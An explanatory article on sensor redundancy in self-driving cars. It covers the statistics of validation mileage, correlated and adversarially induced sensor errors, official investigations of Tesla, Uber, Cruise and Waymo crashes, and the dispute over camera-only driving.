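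Even a test with no fatal errors has to be long enough to rule out luck. The required distance is −ln(*α*)/*p*, where *p* is the permitted rate of fatal errors per kilometre and *α* is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion. For *α* = 5 per cent, this is about three times the permitted average distance between fatal errors, or 15 billion kilometres. Checking the perception software directly would also require people to label the recordings. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one image every 10 metres would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

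In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set a target failure probability of one in a billion per hour. They estimate that proving this directly would require recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year. They therefore recommend building subsystems that use different sensors and fail almost independently, and validating each one separately on far less data.

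Testing the subsystems separately takes less driving because *p* is squared. If two independent subsystems are allowed to fail together only once in 5 billion kilometres, each is allowed to fail once in about 70,000 kilometres. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, each subsystem must then be tested for about 261,000 kilometres without a failure. The two tests together are about 28,700 times shorter than the direct test.

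Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, makes the same argument using failure rates per hour. Weast, who worked at Intel when it was Mobileye's parent company, proposes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Each subsystem could then be less reliable than a human driver, who causes an injury about once in 50,000 hours by Weast's estimate. He expects that 100 test cars could demonstrate the required failure rate for each subsystem within a few months.

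These calculations count a failure only when both subsystems fail, so each one must be able to trigger the brakes alone. Under this "either" rule, the car also brakes whenever one subsystem detects a phantom. Weast regards needless braking as uncomfortable but harmless as long as other drivers keep a safe distance.

### Is near-independence realistic?

The Mobileye researchers acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but they still think the sensors' errors are probably close to independent. The same weather can cause different errors, which supports their view. Fog may hide a car from the camera while its droplets make the lidar report an object that isn't there, in which case the two sensors would not both miss the car. But fog can also hide the car from both sensors.

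The argument holds even if the subsystems are not perfectly independent. If two subsystems fail together ten times as often as independent ones would, each has to be about three times as reliable, which roughly triples the test distance. Even then, the saving in test distance would be very large.

However, the factor may not stay at ten as the subsystems improve. With a correlation of 0.1, joint failures are eleven times as frequent as they would be if the subsystems failed independently when each fails in 1 per cent of cases, and about 7,000 times as frequent when each fails once in 70,000 kilometres. At that correlation, each subsystem would have to go 500 million kilometres between failures to meet the target of one joint failure in 5 billion kilometres. The two tests would take 3.7 billion kilometres in total, a quarter of the direct test instead of a tiny fraction.

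The correlation will probably not fall by itself as engineers improve the sensors. Comparing two sensors reveals an error that only one of them makes, so engineers can correct its cause, but it does not reveal an error they share. Engineers who rely on cross-checks therefore tend to remove the independent errors first and leave the shared ones.

Testing the subsystems separately keeps most of its reduction in test distance only if the correlation between their failures is about as small as the failure rate itself, or roughly 0.000014 in this example. Engineers would struggle to demonstrate such a low value by driving. Once they know how often each subsystem fails, proving that the correlation is low enough amounts to proving that joint failures are rare enough, which takes the same 15 billion kilometres that separate testing was meant to avoid.

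Separate validation can still work, but it needs some evidence besides distance driven. Engineers can measure joint errors in fog, near glass building fronts and in other conditions likely to affect both sensors. They can also count minor joint errors, such as both sensors losing track of a car for a tenth of a second, which happen far more often than fatal ones. Neither method can rule out a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

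### Deliberate agreement

An attacker can make two sensors err together even where their errors would not naturally be correlated. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues studied how an object can deceive both sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, cite this study as one of a few on such objects, including 3D-printed ones. One object can affect both sensors because its surface determines both the camera's image and the points the lidar returns. As the 2021 title indicates, the danger is that both sensors miss the object, so comparing them would not reveal it.

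Khan and Hasan studied the opposite case, a phantom that appears in both sensors' data. They edited 400 recorded scenes from KITTI, adding a false car to 200 and a false pedestrian to the other 200, at distances of 20 to 40 metres. They put each false object in the same position in the image and the point cloud. They counted a success if the detector reported an object of the right class at the intended place with confidence above 0.5.

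| False object | Accepted | Mean confidence when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 (83%) | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 (85.5%) | 0.66 |

The result suggests that a detector may treat false data that matches across sensors much like a real object. This is unsurprising, since the researchers took the false objects from other scenes in the same dataset. A detector that rejected them might also reject real cars and pedestrians.

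The experiment does not show that the network was fooled because the sensors agreed. Khan and Hasan report no comparison in which they changed only the lidar data or only the image, and none in which the two additions contradicted each other. They tested one detection network, PointPillars, whose original version uses only point clouds. In You and colleagues' test of spoofed lidar data, PointPillars detected most of the false cars and pedestrians without any camera data. Those objects were closer and came from a different dataset, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make it plausible that the lidar data alone would have fooled the network in Khan and Hasan's test too.

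Khan and Hasan also built no attack hardware, and they acknowledge that their simulation leaves out sensor noise, changing light and synchronization problems. On a real road, an attacker would have to produce both signals at the right place and time while the target car was moving. The 85.5 per cent is therefore the share of false objects the detector accepted once they were in the data, not the chance of a successful attack on a car.

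### What can still expose a shared error

A third modality helps if it is not affected by whatever caused the other two to fail. In the fog example, the camera and the lidar missed the same obstacle in 0.127 per cent of cases. Suppose the car also has a radar that misses 5 per cent of obstacles in any weather, independently of the other two. All three then miss the same obstacle in only 0.006 per cent of cases, a twentieth as often. But this helps only if the car reacts when the radar alone detects an obstacle. In a majority vote, the camera and the lidar would outvote the radar, much as the two frozen sensors prevailed over the working one on flight 888T.

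*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) compares sensors with overlapping views, such as radars along a four-lane highway, to find a faulty sensor that misses objects or reports unexpected ones. It assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time. If fog or a shared software error affects most of the sensors, such a method could identify a working sensor as faulty.

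Radar adds another measurement that an attacker must imitate to create a phantom object. To fake a car approaching at 10 metres per second, the attacker needs a radar echo with the matching Doppler shift, as well as a matching image and point cloud. This makes the attack harder, though attackers can spoof radar too.

Checking for consistency over time can expose a phantom that appears suddenly or moves in a way no real object could. In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues note that a false reading causes harm only if it survives the later steps of fusion, tracking and planning. They rate an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames as only moderately continuous, but add that tracking software can maintain the phantom through frames in which the attack fails. Khan and Hasan tested separate scenes rather than following a phantom over time, so their results don't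 show whether it would have survived tracking.

Checking readings over time helps less against illusions with natural causes. Fog can last for hours, and a car reflected in a window moves like a real car. Successive frames also depend on one another, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent observations would. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* notes that a tracked object's score changes only gradually, so an object that seems implausible at one moment will probably still seem so at the next.

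A stored map was made on another day, when the air may have been clear and the sensors clean. It can show that an apparent car is behind a shop window, where there is no road, or that a bright stripe on the asphalt was not there before. But a map contains no pedestrians or moving cars, and roadworks can make it wrong. It may also share errors with the sensors. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-driving cars typically find their position by satellite navigation or by comparing camera data with a detailed map. If the camera data lead the software to the wrong position, the software compares the scene with the wrong part of the map.

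Other vehicles and roadside sensors can view the scene from a different position. A reflection that looks like a car from one direction may be absent or appear elsewhere from across the junction, and a pedestrian hidden behind a van may be visible from there. But a second vehicle in the same fog has the same difficulty as the first. Its messages can also be late, wrong or forged, so the receiving car would have to check them against its own sensors before relying on them.

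## Crashes and false braking on public roads

Two American agencies investigate failures of automated cars in traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of crashes and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls, which for automated cars often require only a software update. Readers can use the agencies' documents to consider, in each case, whether a second kind of sensor could have exposed the error.

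Whether comparing sensors can reveal an error depends largely on where the error arose. In a sensing error, the software is wrong about what is currently around the car. It may have missed a truck or misjudged its distance, for example. A second kind of sensor can expose this error if it detects the truck correctly, because the two reports will differ. In an interpretation error, the software locates the object correctly but draws a false conclusion about it, such as where it will go next. A second sensor would confirm the correct location, so the comparison would not reveal the error. Misclassification falls between these two cases, since a second detector may classify the same object differently.

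### A truck across the road in Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 miles per hour (119 km/h) near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its lane. The car had a forward-facing camera and a radar, but it neither braked nor warned the driver. It went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the recorded data contain no sign that the system identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

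The car did have a cross-check of sorts. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) explains that the emergency brake worked only if camera and radar agreed, which is the "both" rule. But the rule probably did not decide the outcome, because NHTSA gives a reason why each system would have failed to report the trailer:

- **Camera:** The image-processing chip, made by Mobileye, classified vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rear ends. The side of a trailer did not count as a target.
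- **Radar:** Engineers had designed the radar system for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was crossing.

If neither system reported a target, the car would not have braked under the "either" rule. The weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car, so fog and glare did not contribute. The two systems failed together because their developers had built both to prevent rear-end collisions. This was a common-cause design failure, which using sensors with different physics does not protect against.

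NHTSA does not say whether the radar received an echo from the trailer. Because the trailer was crossing at roughly a right angle, its echo would have had about the same Doppler shift as one from a bridge. A lidar would probably have recorded the trailer's side as a vertical surface across the lane. That would have helped only if the software had braked for any large object in the way, whatever its class or direction.

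The limitation was common at the time. None of the dozen carmakers and several suppliers that NHTSA asked had designed emergency brakes for cars up to model year 2016 to react to crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing dummy vehicle. One reason, according to an earlier government test programme, was the difficulty of braking for such crashes without also causing more false braking.

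NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla. NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on Autopilot. In the 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to the car driver for at least seven seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 91 metres to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in less than three seconds.

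### A pedestrian with changing labels in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a converted Volvo, had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The NTSB used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
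|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn (lidar) | Along the next lane and standing still in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
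| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. If it then kept classifying her as a vehicle or bicycle for a moment, it assumed she would follow her lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

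Discarding her earlier positions was especially harmful because she was walking almost at a right angle to the car's path. Doppler shift does not measure sideways movement, so the software could infer hers only from those earlier positions.

By a rough calculation, the car was 50 metres from the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. If the software had kept her earlier positions and recognized that she was crossing, the car could still have stopped in time.

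The software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert her. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. After the delay, the car began to slow only gradually, since Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. The delay mattered less than the seconds lost before it, because even if the car had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39.

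A cross-check of whether an object was present would have passed, because both radar and lidar had detected one. A comparison of classes might have raised an alarm about five seconds before the impact, when the classification changed from "vehicle", based on radar, to "unknown object", based on lidar. The NTSB's timeline does not attribute any classification to the cameras, so it is uncertain whether they could have resolved the disagreement. A check on the lidar data alone could also have worked, because when an object's class changes several times in a second, the software has not reliably identified it.

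Two other safeguards were missing. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was switched off during Uber's tests. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### Teslas that braked for nothing

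Uber's one-second delay and Tesla's two-sensor rule both reduced the risk of braking for objects that weren't there. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into such false braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. Drivers reported that their cars had slowed suddenly with nothing ahead while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system was on. The investigation did not cover the separate emergency braking system.

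The first row below comes from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the second from NHTSA's (2022) letter to Tesla, and the third from the closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

| Date | Complaints to NHTSA | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2022 | 354 | 416,000 (estimate) |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | Not stated |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 | 695,000 |

Tesla had received another 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as NHTSA had. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports in total. It identified no crashes or injuries and closed the case without requiring Tesla to act. The official counts differ slightly because the closing report gives 314 complaints for the opening date instead of 354.

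Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. That is a deceleration of 1.5 to 9 metres per second squared, which ranges from ordinary braking to an emergency stop. NHTSA considered the danger low because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. Drivers also usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Nobody could do this in a driverless car, so NHTSA's finding of low risk may not apply to robotaxis.

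In mid-2021, Tesla switched from combining camera and radar data to using cameras alone. NHTSA reports that some patterns in the company's data coincided with this change. Many complaints also mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. A car that required radar to confirm an obstacle would not have braked for a shadow.

But this doesn't prove that removing the radar caused the false braking. New software may have more errors at first, whatever sensors it uses, and the drivers who mentioned shadows did not know what had triggered the brakes. Radar can also cause false braking, for example at bridges and metal plates. NHTSA's closing report does not give separate rates for cars with and without radar.

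The complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the problem, so better camera software may have removed many of the phantoms without a second kind of sensor. However, NHTSA found that complaints rose around recalls and news reports, so part of the decline could be due to fewer drivers bothering to complain.

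### A bus that bent in the middle

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, collided in San Francisco with an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. Cruise's cars had cameras, lidar and radar. The BRAKE Report's *Cruise recalls robotaxis after crash* quotes the company's explanation. The car's software first detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop in front of it, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software could wrongly infer that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it.

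The rear of the bus was directly ahead, where all three kinds of sensor should have been able to detect it. Cruise does not report what each sensor measured, but its account describes a false prediction rather than a missed object. In the formal definition's terms, the error was in *f*, the part of the car's model that determines what can happen next, not in *h*, which links the world to the sensor data.

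Comparing the software's prediction with the latest measurements would have helped. If the software expects the rear section to keep moving but the distance to it is shrinking, the prediction is wrong, and a single sensor is enough to show this. Comparing the sensors with one another would not have helped, because they had the same view of the rear section and none could detect the front.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes the defect as a risk of inaccurately predicting the movement of articulated vehicles in rare circumstances. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 300 affected vehicles.

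### Waymo's chains, gates and poles

Waymo's robotaxis also combine cameras, lidar and radar, but several have hit stationary objects. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024, and its opening report lists collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles (NHTSA, 2024). The agency later said that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects" (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

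Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more such collisions between February and December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo left the field for the cause blank and attributed the collisions to how its system detected the object or responded to the detection, without saying which applied in each case. A detection problem would be a sensing error and a response problem would be an interpretation error, so the report does not show whether better cross-checks would have helped.

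A chain can be hard for several kinds of sensor to detect at once. In the example camera used earlier, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a chain 2 centimetres thick is only one pixel high at 20 metres. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the rows of points are 14 centimetres apart at that distance, so much of the chain can fall between them. A radar may receive an echo from the metal, but its software might discard it as stationary clutter. Waymo's sensors may resolve finer detail than this, but they could still all miss the chain.

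Two crash reports suggest that failing to detect a gate arm is not always why a car hits it. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467*, a copy of a report to NHTSA, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a closed barrier arm at a Los Angeles car park in July 2025, then drove forward at about 2 miles per hour and hit the arm. The car had evidently detected the barrier, at least at first. Either it lost track of the arm at close range or the software wrongly determined that it could proceed.

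Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10561* describes a collision in Atlanta in April 2025. A Waymo car had stopped behind another car at a closed gate. The gate's arm rose to let the first car through, and the Waymo later collided with the arm. Its software may have treated the open gate as permission for both cars to pass. Both collisions happened after Waymo had finished installing the recall's software update in December 2024. Waymo says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but its recall report gives no collision rate from before or after the update.

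An unoccupied Waymo car also hit a utility pole in May 2024. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), an update from the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the 2024 recall covered 672 vehicles. A lidar should easily detect a solid, upright pole at close range, so the software more likely responded incorrectly to the pole than failed to detect it, though this is an inference from the physics.

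### School buses and a hidden child

Waymo identified the error more clearly in a more recent recall. In 2025, NHTSA investigated a robotaxi that had driven around a school bus and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software could prioritise not blocking other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour. Correctly detecting the bus, its red lights and its stop arm would not have prevented the error, because the software ranked two driving rules in the wrong order.

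In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. The SUV may have hidden the child from every sensor on the car. If so, the cameras, lidar and radar could all have correctly detected a clear lane until the child appeared. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough near an elementary school during drop-off time. A car can slow down in such a place without detecting a child, because the parked cars and the time of day are reason enough to expect one.

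### What crash reports can establish about sensors

Most of the cases involving cars with three modalities seem to involve interpretation errors or have no established cause. The clearest case of both modalities missing an object involved the Tesla, which had only a camera and a radar. This pattern would be expected if additional modalities prevented many sensing errors. But there are few cases, and the cars differed in age, software and purpose. The Tesla also had a human driver who was supposed to supervise it.

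Comparing how often such failures occur requires knowing how far the cars drove and how often they met the hazard. Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA (2025). The 16 barrier collisions in Waymo's recall report therefore amount to at least one for every 6.25 million miles, but most of those miles contained no chain or gate. The report doesn't state how often the cars met barriers. The failure rate would be 0.016 per cent if they had met them 100,000 times, and 1.6 per cent if they had met them 1,000 times.

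Sources differ on the number of incidents in the Waymo investigation. Husch Blackwell counts 22 incidents, including 17 collisions, with no reported injuries. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives 367 reports, 109 crashes and one injury. The smaller count may date from the start of the investigation and the larger one from its end.

Crash reports also leave out the successes of cross-checks. If a radar detects a car that the camera has missed and the vehicle brakes in time, there is no crash to report. False braking is easy to overlook too, because it usually causes only annoyance. A company could compare such events in its own driving data, including how often each sensor alone detected a real obstacle, but outsiders would depend on what it chose to publish.

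Investigators can face the same problem after a crash. In Williston, the images they recovered from the Tesla came from an unrelated event, so they could not examine what the camera recorded before the collision. They also needed Tesla's software to read the rest of the data. After a Model 3 hit a crossing semitrailer on US Highway 441, Tesla gave NTSB about six seconds of video from the forward camera. Such a video can show whether the trailer was visible, but not whether the software detected it. The published Los Angeles and Atlanta reports leave out the exact dates and places, so outsiders can't easily look up the weather or examine the barrier.

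The Tempe crash is better documented because Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data and the software's classifications. In its Williston report, the NTSB had already recommended that automated cars record data in a standard form that investigators can read. The recommendation focused on data showing whether the driver or the automation was in control and what each did. To determine whether a cross-check could have prevented a crash, investigators would also need each sensor's object list from before the software merged the lists.

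## The dispute over driving with cameras alone

Tesla and Waymo disagree about how many kinds of sensor a self-driving car needs. Tesla's driving software relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. If Tesla is right, a second kind of sensor adds cost and may make a car less safe.

### What Tesla removed

Tesla began delivering the Model 3 and Model Y without radar in North America in May 2021, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Says Model 3/Y Deliveries From May 2021 No Longer Include Radar* (2021). It did the same with the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to a Tesla support document. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that a software update switched off the radar in older cars.

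In October 2022, Tesla announced that it would also remove the ultrasonic sensors. Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision* reports that an "occupancy network" replaced them, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate which parts of the space around the car are occupied.

Tesla limited automatic steering in the cars without radar to 75 miles per hour or less until May 2022, according to Electrek (2022). The company also claimed that the Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their active safety ratings without radar, as Thubron reports in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. Such ratings come from standardized tests, so they are weak evidence of how the cars perform in fog or low sun.

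### Tesla's reasons

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors create conflicts. In August 2025 he wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor wins if they disagree with the cameras. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes this post and private messages Musk sent the site's editor in May 2021. In the messages, he wrote that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more error than useful information.

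Musk also conceded in 2021 that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but claimed that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, says that it did exist and has since become common. Musk's concession narrows his objection from second sensors in general to the radar available to Tesla at the time. A radar that measures height poorly can be a nuisance, for instance at bridges.

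Musk also argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. In January 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, similarly described self-driving as a problem of AI and not of sensors, according to Crypto News Navigator. According to Contrary Research (2025), Musk considers lidar and radar too expensive and harder to deploy on a large scale.

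### The case for lidar and radar

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that people can drive by sight. In a talk reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he said cameras were a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he said that for a car meant to be much safer than a human driver, "weak sensing" makes safety gains level off too early. By his estimate, each further "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about ten times as much effort as the last. A system that improves quickly at first may therefore still fall short of the reliability a driverless car needs.

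Dolgov showed recordings in which a camera image contained almost nothing useful while the lidar data clearly showed people. In one, a pedestrian stood beside a road in a Phoenix dust storm. In another, children chased dogs across an unlit street. He also described a Waymo car that caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Waymo selected these examples, so they show that such situations occur but not how often.

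Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

Unlike the Mobileye researchers, who proposed separate subsystems that can each prevent a crash if the other fails, Dolgov said that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other". Waymo's software encodes each sensor's data with a separate neural network, then merges the results into one view of the scene. This resembles middle fusion, which does not necessarily report a contradiction between sensors. Dolgov's examples support using several kinds of sensor, but they don't show whether Waymo's cars also explicitly check one sensor against another.

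### When a second sensor makes an estimate worse

Musk's question about which sensor wins assumes that the software has to choose one. If both sensors measure the same distance, the software can average their readings and give the noisier one less weight. Suppose a camera's distance estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre and a second sensor's has one of 3 metres. If their errors are independent and the second sensor gets the weight *w*, the standard deviation of the average is

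*σ* = √((1 − *w*)² · 1² + *w*² · 3²)

| Weight of the noisier sensor | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 (camera alone) | 1.00 m |
| 0.1 | 0.95 m |
| 0.2 | 1.00 m |
| 0.3 | 1.14 m |
| 0.5 | 1.58 m |

The best weight for the noisier sensor is 0.1, the camera's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. At this weight, even a sensor three times as noisy as the camera improves the estimate, though only by 5 per cent. A weight above 0.2, twice the best value, makes the estimate worse than the camera's alone. The same limit of twice the best weight applies to any pair of independent sensors without systematic errors.

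Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quotes, made this argument against Musk, saying that fusion gives a better estimate than any single sensor can. That is true if the sensors are weighted correctly. But if developers believed the second sensor's standard deviation was 1.5 metres when it was actually 3, they would give it a weight of 0.31, and the weighted average would be 15 per cent worse than the camera alone.

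Shared errors have a similar effect. If the two sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the weight of 0.1, which would be ideal for independent errors, gives a standard deviation of 1.03 metres, slightly worse than the camera's. The right weight also changes with the weather.

Averaging also can't settle whether an object exists. If a radar reports an obstacle under a bridge and the camera reports an empty road, there is only one distance and nothing to average it with. The software then has to weigh the reports by how often each sensor makes that kind of error, as in the earlier calculation with odds. In theory, using both reports can't make its decisions worse on average, because software with accurate error rates could ignore a useless report. But developers have to estimate those rates, and a neural network may learn inaccurate ones, as the fog tests by Dong and colleagues suggest.

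Musk is therefore right that a second sensor can reduce safety, but the cause is poor fusion, not disagreement between the sensors. Removing the radar eliminates its errors, such as the obstacle under the bridge. But if the camera misses a lorry that the radar would have detected, removing the radar hides the camera's error without correcting it. Whether a particular car is safer without radar depends on how often each case occurs and how much harm it does.

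### What human driving proves

Human drivers show that vision can provide enough information to drive at a human level of safety. A particular set of cameras and neural network may still fall short of that level, because it may fail in situations that people handle correctly.

People have trouble in glare and fog too. A careful driver who can see only 40 metres ahead slows down enough to stop within that distance, and a camera-only car could do the same. If it took half a second to react and then braked at 6 metres per second squared, it would have to stay below about 19 metres per second (68 km/h). But the car must first recognize that its view is poor. A driver usually notices fog immediately, while software may classify a grey image as an empty road.

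### Cost and training data

Waymo's current cars have 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Crypto News Navigator, and the next version will have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that Tesla's planned robotaxi, the Cybercab, will have eight cameras and no lidar or radar.

Reliable prices for complete systems are scarce. Dolgov said that Waymo had cut the cost drastically with each of its six generations of hardware, and he warned against basing decisions on today's lidar prices. Electrek had heard that Waymo was close to a total cost of about $60,000 for a car with all its sensors and computers, and put Tesla's cost advantage at about $20,000 per car. It names no source for the $60,000, so these figures are rough. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced in late 2024 that its ATX lidar, designed for ordinary passenger cars, would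 cost less than $200.

An extra $20,000 for sensors matters less for a robotaxi than for a private car. If a robotaxi drives 300,000 miles, that is less than 7 cents a mile. A private buyer would have to pay it up front for a car that is parked most of the day. Adding even a $200 sensor to 3.2 million cars would cost $640 million, which helps explain why a company that sells cars to the public cares more about sensor prices than one that operates a taxi fleet.

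Cheap hardware also lets Tesla collect data from many more cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post in which the company said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Tesla concluded that "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), its most advanced driver-assistance system, can react safely to any situation, however rare. The stated pace is about 206 million miles a day, nearly as many as the 220 million that Waymo's cars have driven in total with passengers and no driver.

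So many miles should help Tesla find rare objects and train its software to recognize them. But more training images cannot recover a pedestrian lost in saturated pixels. Developers also have to find the software's errors before they can correct them. Driver takeovers and crashes reveal some errors. If the camera misses a car in the next lane and no takeover or crash follows, the error may go unnoticed, whereas a radar mounted alongside the camera could have detected the other car.

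### The painted wall

In March 2025, the American YouTuber Mark Rober published *Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?*, a video in which a Tesla Model Y drove through a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road behind it. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. A second car, with a lidar made by Luminar, stopped in front of the wall. The Tesla also hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, while the lidar car stopped.

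Critics objected that Rober had tested Autopilot rather than the more advanced FSD, and that Luminar had an interest in the result. The footage also appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the car hit the wall, which led to a dispute about whether it had been properly engaged. The two cars differed in more than their sensors, so the video does not isolate the effect of lidar.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test with FSD soon afterwards. A Model Y with Tesla's older computer did not react to the wall, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with the newer computer and newer software stopped by itself. Both vehicles relied on cameras, so the Cybertruck's stop shows that a camera system can detect such a wall. The test doesn't show whether the software, the computer or the cameras made the difference, and a few runs cannot establish how reliably the Cybertruck would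 stop.

A camera system could detect a painted wall by measuring how quickly objects in the painting appear to grow as the car approaches. Suppose the wall is 40 metres ahead and the painting includes a tree that appears to be 100 metres away. After the car drives 10 metres, a real tree at that distance would look 100/90 = 1.11 times as large as before, but the painted tree looks 40/30 = 1.33 times as large. If the painting showed another vehicle, software could treat the extra growth as that vehicle moving closer, but it can rule out this explanation for a tree because trees don't move.

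The software has little time to find this clue. At 18 metres per second (40 mph), the car covers those 10 metres in just over half a second. It then has 30 metres left and needs 27 to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A lidar can measure the flat surface from 40 metres away in its first scan.

Drivers are unlikely to meet a painted wall, so it matters little in practice. Fog is much more common, and software cannot recover an object's contrast once it is too faint for the camera to record.

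### The investigation into poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes of Teslas that were using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. One was fatal and another injured one person.

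The alleged defect is in software that Tesla calls degradation detection, which it introduced when it began to drop radar in 2021. The software was meant to recognize when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. The agency also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

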